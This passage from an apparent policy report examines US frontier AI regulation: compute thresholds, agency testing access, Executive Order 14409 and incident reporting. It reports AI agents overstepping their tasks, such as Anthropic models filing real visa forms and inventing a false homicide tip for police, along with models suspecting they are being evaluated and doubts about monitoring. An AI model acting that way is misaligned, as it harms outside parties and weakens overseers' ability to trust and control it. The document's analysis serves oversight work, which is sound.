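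California and New York also copied this threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, used the same threshold but also required a training cost of more than $100 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The governor vetoed it. New York's legislature used both conditions in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it closer to SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

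| Law or proposal | Training compute | Cost or company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | none | rescinded in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | training cost above $100 million | vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | annual revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | in force |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 10²⁶ | training cost above $100 million | signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |
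| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | bill |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none, and regulators can also designate smaller models | in force |

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that put the higher number in doubt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same computation.

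backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the total includes reinforcement learning. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter under that post thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. If so, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but only its models above the threshold count as frontier models. It could release the others without the transparency report that the law otherwise requires, and would not have to report incidents involving them. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that reliance on this threshold had already left an incident connected with the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

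The threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, projects that a fixed threshold will cover many models over time unless regulators raise it. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold can include ordinary models and miss some very capable ones at the same time, because computing gets cheaper and better algorithms need less of it.

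The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms, but would allow the Under Secretary only to raise it. An agency has little chance of persuading a judge that a power to "increase" a number includes lowering it, and had little chance even before Loper Bright. If Kaplan's figures are typical of where the industry is going, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold.

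California will have to face the problem sooner, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether the legislature should update the definitions in SB 53. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders have trouble verifying it. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Outside estimates can also be far off. The commenter on LessWrong had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ and lowered the guess after Kaplan's post.

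The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, because SB 53 treats all operations alike. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, and the same commenter says Nvidia's newest generation is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers could therefore record about four times as many operations in the same time on the same machines.

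### Capability and spending as triggers

A trigger based on capability would be closer to what the public worries about. Kaplan's figures, as Radar Digital reports them, show that capability can change even when pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, barely does. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 against 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, so the comparison among Claude models is more reliable.

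Capability is harder to write into law because nobody can measure it until the model exists. A rule might cover any model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer with simple scaffolding might measure 55%, while a government tester with better tools might measure 65% on the same model. Chance alone gives a score of 60% on a 100-task test a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and reducing that to two points would take around 2,300 tasks. An agency that used such a threshold would need people to build the test, keep its answers out of training data and replace it when it becomes too easy for new models.

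The federal government has nevertheless chosen this approach for cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, has the NSA use a classified benchmark to designate "covered frontier models." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order itself did not define that term. Companies can't easily plan around a test they aren't allowed to see, although secrecy makes the test harder to game.

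Spending is the easiest trigger for a government to check, since accountants already know how to audit it. SB 1047 calculated training cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. At $1 an hour, it costs $69 million and falls below the bill's $100 million line, though the model is just as dangerous. Revenue and total research spending are steadier, but they describe the company rather than the model, so they would miss a small firm that starts from freely downloadable weights and trains them cheaply for something harmful. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

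Combining the triggers helps, but people still disagree about where to set them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained in October that Anthropic's draft bill, which sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The company's June framework would exempt any start-up that stays below its limits on both revenue and research spending. That answers much of the objection for now, though a successful start-up could quickly exceed either limit. A low compute threshold with a company-size test, followed by capability tests to decide what a developer must do, looks like the most workable arrangement, but it would also require the most of the agency's staff.

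### Where Congress gets its advice

Loper Bright has moved more of the technical drafting to Congress, so it matters who advises legislators. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to computer security. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats ran the office. A permanent staff of fewer than 200 organised its studies, and panels of outside specialists and interested parties criticised the drafts. The reports often took more than a year, and some Republicans thought they were slow or biased. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it.

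GAO has since taken over part of this work. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, has assessed how companies train generative AI and how the technology affects people and the environment. These reports explain a field and lay out policy options. A committee will probably ask someone else when it has a question to settle within days, such as whether "trained" should include distillation, where one model learns from another's output.

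The Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that answers questions from members of Congress and their staff, is quicker. Its paper on Executive Order 14409 came out five weeks after the order and identified several gaps. For example, companies could decline to take part, and the order provided no new money for its cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central office for information about AI-related weaknesses. This kind of analysis helps a legislator decide whether to replace a voluntary scheme with a compulsory one, but choosing the right benchmark requires testing models.

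In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, calls Congress unprepared. She proposes a commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers and independent experts that would report within six months, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. A commission could settle which powers an agency should have, but it would be less help with a threshold that needs yearly review, unless Congress kept some of the commission's staff.

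### Can an agency borrow its expertise?

One can reasonably argue that agencies need few AI experts of their own, because developers know their models best, private evaluators can pay better than the government, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed private organisations assess the largest developers. Regulators in other fields already rely on outsiders. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for instance, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their employers' planes.

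The FAA's experience with the Boeing 737 MAX is also the best-known argument on the other side. After two crashes killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the flight control software, and had been too little involved in the work, to assess Boeing's certification plans independently. The agency had drawn on plenty of outside expertise but had too few people in the right positions to notice what Boeing's engineers had not made clear.

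Agencies can borrow technical knowledge about AI from companies only to the extent that the companies are willing to supply it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation and found that the company had worked out the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods or threshold definitions. Policymakers would have to develop much of the rest. Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026). Outside critics caught that problem without an agency's help, which is a point in favour of borrowing, at least while a draft is public.

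Confidential evidence is harder to deal with. The evaluation group METR spent part of autumn 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. An official who wanted to base a rule on the assessment would have to trust METR's interpretation, or obtain the evidence and have someone on staff who could reach their own.

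The FRONTIER Act would also leave this need in place. Before licensing an outside assessor, the Under Secretary would have to find every element of its plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Panels of experts could advise, but the official would have to make the finding and defend it in court. An official who could not design such benchmarks would struggle to tell good ones from bad, much as the VA's officials struggled to set criteria for comparing vendors.

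An agency can do all of this with a smaller staff than the companies have. The Office of Technology Assessment relied on outside experts for most of its expertise, and its own staff knew enough to choose the panels and question what they were told. An AI regulator could probably do the same with a few dozen people, if some of them had trained or tested large models themselves.

The history of the 10²⁶ threshold suggests that a lack of expertise was only part of the difficulty. Anyone could have learned from published research in 2024 that the number would need updating. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that the lower threshold it now favours would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. To check that last claim, an official would need training figures from all the large developers, which no federal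 law requires them to report routinely.

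## How agencies gain access to models and test them

No federal law gives agencies a general right to examine a model before its release, so they get access through voluntary agreements with developers. What an agency can conclude from a test depends largely on how much of the system the agreement lets it see.

### Levels of access

The most limited kind of access lets an examiner send questions to a model and read its answers, usually through an application programming interface (API), the connection that paying customers' software uses. An examiner of the benefits agent could send it 3,000 invented files and count how many it wrongly closed, but would have to guess why.

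Question-and-answer tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a failure may be due to poor scaffolding or a badly worded prompt. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI (now called CAISSI), the Chinese model scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics problems without a prompt from the developer.

Refusals are also hard to interpret because they can come from the model itself or from separate programs called classifiers. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers that block suspicious questions or answers. Developers that signed testing agreements in May 2026 may therefore give the government versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Examiners can test a model with and without its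 classifiers to learn how much of its safety depends on them, which matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without any classifiers.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can reveal whether the model suspected it was being tested, although it isn't always a complete account of how the model reached its answer. Logs of real use are also valuable because they record what a model did outside tests. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, so a test just before release comes too late for some of the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies.

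An examiner who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines. They can train it further to find out what someone with a stolen copy could make it do, and they can study the numbers it computes as it runs. They can also keep the test questions from the developer, which matters for classified tests because an agency can't send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers. Training records can show things that are hard to learn from the weights, such as whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may only mean that the model had seen the answers.

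The center's deepest access is to some foreign models. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, whereas it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through an API.

### A test from agreement to result

The center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes their purpose as evaluating models before release and doing other research. The agreements also allow tests after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the center has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. The center could repeat a few tests after release to check that a company had released the same model it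 delivered. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing results.

The center needed no agreement with Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2, because the company had released the model's weights on 16 June. It ran the same tests on American models, using versions of them without classifiers or other external safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its own set-up for errors.

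One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives the model a copy of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Each copy contains one of 41 known weaknesses, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can from that weakness. CTF-Archive consists of difficult security puzzles. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model has to fix problems people reported in public software projects. In PortBench, which the center built and keeps private, the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

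| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | public | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 scored 14 points below Anthropic's Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, but 38 points below it on PortBench, the center's private test. The public test may be too easy to separate the best models, or its problems may have been in some models' training data. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it did clearly worse than the older Opus 4.6. An agency that relied on Z.ai's claim would have overrated the model.

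To combine many tests into one comparison, the center uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A difference of *d* points between two models on the resulting scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10^(*d*/400).

If a model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points lower will solve it about one time in eleven. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old, in cyber skills.

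The center tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which require similar skills but aren't openly malicious. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. The exact rate matters less for GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

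The public could read this assessment a month after the model's release. When the center tests an unreleased American model, the company and other agencies may learn the results, but nobody has to publish them or act on them. The center can't order a developer to fix a weakness or delay a release, and no other agency has to step in when a model does badly. A developer may still make changes because it agrees with the findings or worries about what other parts of the government might do.

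### Executive Order 14409

President Trump created a second route for testing on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities. NSA's director decides when a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult and doesn't name the center. It deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model.

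Developers can volunteer to have an unreleased model assessed. If it is a covered frontier model, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators that want to strengthen their defences. The public may get the model later still. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

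The order expressly bars officials from reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have imposed such a requirement without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

The bar doesn't remove powers that officials have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had reportedly agreed to a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think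 tank regularly criticizes the administration, but some of its evidence comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who publicly called the limited launch bad news, so the company probably didn't want the delay. Still, one delayed launch is weak evidence of a standing licensing system.

### After the August deadline

The framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said it had been ready on time, but the White House would not say what was in it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell who would count as a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could be one. The framework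 was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it.

By the autumn, participating companies had a finished framework, and the center had its older agreements. The public cannot check whether the NSA has designated any models, or which ones.

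The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation with developers, which Washington can't expect from Chinese ones. Agencies can test an open model without anyone's permission, but usually only after its release, when the developer can no longer take it back.

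Participation carries some risk for companies. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials may ask more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that federal computers holding the answers could become targets. It also notes that the review period may be too short to find every danger.

Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their hacking tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The screen would have the usual faults of a compute threshold, but a mistake would do less harm here because the only consequence for a developer would be an unnecessary test.

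Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a more basic objection, which is that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error in either step. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

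This would protect the assessors from pressure by developers better than from pressure by the government. The Defense Department sponsors these research centers and NSA is part of it, so the centers might hesitate to tell their sponsor that its benchmark is wrong. They would be more independent if they also reported to Congress. Another round of assessment would also take time, which matters when the government may have a model for only 30 days.

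### The pause in publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo, the report relied on unnamed sources, and Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models for the government's own use. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, so the reason for the pause has not been officially confirmed.

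On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about the pause (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised NSA's expertise in cybersecurity but asked them to let the center work alongside the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on published findings. He also cited the center's reports on DeepSeek, in which it had warned American businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models.

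Three weeks later, on 17 July, NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), followed on 23 July. So the pause either didn't cover all reports or had ended. Both reports assess Chinese open models, and publishing them disclosed no unreleased American product. Officials probably exempted such models or lifted the pause for them.

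The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for some American models, including Mythos Preview, but only for comparison. The center doesn't seem to have resumed publishing full reports on American models before or around their release, as its predecessor did in late 2024 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A hospital choosing a model can therefore read a detailed federal assessment of Z.ai's product, but little more than a few benchmark scores for OpenAI's.

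### Building and running tests

Tests become less useful once their questions are widely known. NIST is trying to address this with its AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas on its own data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with the center, also uses questions that models should not have seen.

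Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. FedScoop reports that the models generally answered correctly about half the time, and the best did so about 67% of the time. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. Models usually gave an answer even when they had identified that it could help someone do harm. The researchers had expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but did not find this.

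An official cannot tell from an accuracy of 67% whether a novice could use the model to make something dangerous. That depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Testers can measure uplift by giving a safe stand-in task to two randomly chosen groups and letting only one use the model.

Suppose 6 of 30 people succeed without the model, and 12 of another 30 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 23 points, so there may be no uplift. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 150 people in each group. A center with a budget of around $10 million can't do that for every model and every danger. It has at least begun to collect advice on method. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft.

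People disagree about how much of a test to publish. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised tests with results that people can interpret. Taylor set up the center at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Publishing tests would help outsiders find mistakes in them, which they can't do with NSA's classified benchmark. But published questions stop being useful sooner, and a realistic hacking test might also help hackers. Agencies could publish the method, the scoring rules and a few sample questions and keep the rest secret.

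Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm themselves. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the beginning of October. A federal agency that had to stop for that long could miss the entire 30-day window for a new model.

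### When a model may know it is in a test

Testers want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but they can only observe it in situations they set up. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

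A model can consider this possibility and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but the finding makes good test results harder to rely on. If a tester runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. But if the model considers in 960 of them that it might be in a test, a cautious tester might count only the other 40 as evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The limit is then 7.5%, 25 times as high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to the summer, lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

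METR's two reviews of that report suggest what deeper access can change. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers read the internal version of the report but had no other inside information. Anthropic could have cut parts of the review or blocked it, but it removed nothing.

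Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The reassuring conclusion may not hold as new models arrive, since it depends on limits to what the current ones can do.

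Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and a private version of its risk report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

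Anthropic could still redact confidential information from this second review, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. Federal testing agreements could include the same term. Companies could then protect their trade secrets, and members of Congress would know when an agency's conclusion rested on evidence they had not seen.

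## How failures come to the government's notice

Tests before release miss some failures, and agencies can't watch every AI system in use. How soon the government learns of a failure therefore depends mostly on who notices it and whether they report it.

### The path of a report

A report begins with an event, such as a test agent breaking into a real website. The developer may detect it in the agent's logs, or a victim may notice the damage. Whoever detects the event has to classify it by deciding whether it falls under a reporting law or guideline. If it does, they notify an agency, which may warn other companies and agencies.

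An incident can fail to reach the government because the developer doesn't detect it, doesn't classify it as reportable or doesn't submit a report. Suppose agents exceed their instructions 1,000 times in a year. If developers detect 30% of these events, classify half of those as reportable and report 80% of that half, the government receives 120 reports. If better monitoring raises detection to 60%, the government receives 240, although the agents behave no worse. An official who sees only the reports could mistake better monitoring for a growing danger, so agencies also need to know how each company looks for incidents.

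The government can learn of some failures without a report. If the hypothetical benefits office handles food assistance, its state already has to review a random sample of closed and denied cases, and the Agriculture Department rechecks some of them. This sample can show a rise in wrongful closures even if no family complains, but reviewers can't tell from it that an AI agent caused the rise unless the case files record that the office used one. The government has no comparable sample of what agents do inside AI companies.

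Developers also exchange information without going through an agency. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, covered this in slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, and NIST published the slides as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The forum runs a channel for sharing information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, but takes no part in mandatory reporting. Several developers may therefore know about a weakness before any agency does.

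### The visa applications and the police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed unintended actions that its models had taken during tests. In one episode, a model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the episode came to light, and said its systems were never compromised.

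Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached one with a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not the use of forms in general. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

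The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic detected it about ten weeks later, in late September, and told the police in early October, between a few days and two and a half weeks after detecting it. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of detection would have shortened only the time between detection and notice.

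The timing of the visa episode is less clear, because press accounts don't say when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic disclosed the episode publicly 19 to 23 weeks after the May application, depending on the day in May, and six to ten weeks after the August ones. If it found the applications at about the same time as the police tip, detection took four to five months for the first and one to two months for the others, and notice followed within about two weeks. Missing the May application mattered more, because catching it promptly would have given Anthropic at least two months to repair the test before the other 19 went out.

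Neither recipient seems to have realised that an AI model was responsible. The police had a tip that looked like spam, and the State Department had 20 unfinished forms mixed in with those from real applicants. Only Anthropic had the logs linking these events to its tests. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the company briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny.

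### The October guidance

On 16 October, a week after the disclosure, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices are voluntary and fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

A developer should limit each agent's access to what its task requires, state the limits of the task clearly and build a way to stop the agent quickly. Where possible, the developer should also restrict the agent to an approved list of sites. Such a list would have kept the visa model off the State Department's website, but it would not have helped in the police episode, because that test was meant to send the model to random pages. A clear instruction about forms would have mattered more in that case. Developers should also run drills, rate the severity of incidents and give outsiders a way to report problems.

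At the detection stage, developers are asked to monitor agents for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance warns against relying solely on other AI systems for this. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely on them almost entirely, because agents produce more data than people can read. A developer could test its monitor by hiding 50 known examples of misbehaviour in its logs. If the monitor found 45, it would probably catch most events of those kinds, but the test would show little about kinds that nobody had thought to include.

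The response stage covers keeping evidence and shutting down the unwanted activity. Under the guidance, the developer should verify and strengthen an agent's containment before restarting it. Senior executives, once informed of the risks, should also be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The last three practices, on reporting, ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. This is a useful start, but developers still decide what to report.

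### What counts as an incident

Federal law already defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that violates security policies. The information or computer system is the target in such an incident, whereas a control incident originates with an AI agent that has taken significant uninstructed actions. One event can be both, for example if a test agent breaks into another company's server. NIST, NSA and CISA also give examples of control incidents outside computer security, including unauthorised payments, contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

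The visa applications fit this definition fairly well, because the operator meant the model to work on a practice form. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic hadn't forbidden the model to submit forms, but the definition also covers implicit policies, and most people would assume that a test agent shouldn't invent evidence about a murder. Someone would still have to decide whether one tip in a spam folder was "significant". If Anthropic had decided it wasn't, the tip could still have counted as a near-miss, provided it created a foreseeable risk of something worse.

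The agencies haven't described "control incident" consistently. In the document, a control incident may or may not affect anyone outside the company. In its press release four days later, NSA described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on the press release might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring but never left the company's network, even though overseers would want to know about it.

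NIST had proposed different categories in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides for the workshop, proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm caused by misuse or malfunction. If the benefits agent misreads a pay stub, the error would belong in the second category, though it is probably not a control incident. But the slides also suggest that NIST might limit that category to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety, which would probably exclude the benefits cases again. The police tip did little or no harm, so it might be a control incident without belonging in either category.

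NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November. Participants discussed gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. Its list of future work includes updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, helping model developers prepare, and improving monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. It is a little worrying that such basic tasks were still listed as future work after a summer in which several companies' agents had broken into real systems. The October guidance had already covered some of them for agents in training and testing, but not for most ordinary uses of AI.

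### The White House's demand

The White House has taken a firmer tone than the agencies. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, on 4 October. When Anthropic made its disclosure five days later, the Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the Force also demanded cooperation with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional".

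A task force normally can't create a legal duty to report just by announcing it, because such a duty requires a statute or a rule based on a statute. Companies still have good reason to comply, since the administration applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models in June. The larger difficulty is practical, because a company that wants to comply needs to know which events to report, to whom, and how soon. "Immediately" could mean an hour after a monitor raises an alarm or a day after engineers confirm it.

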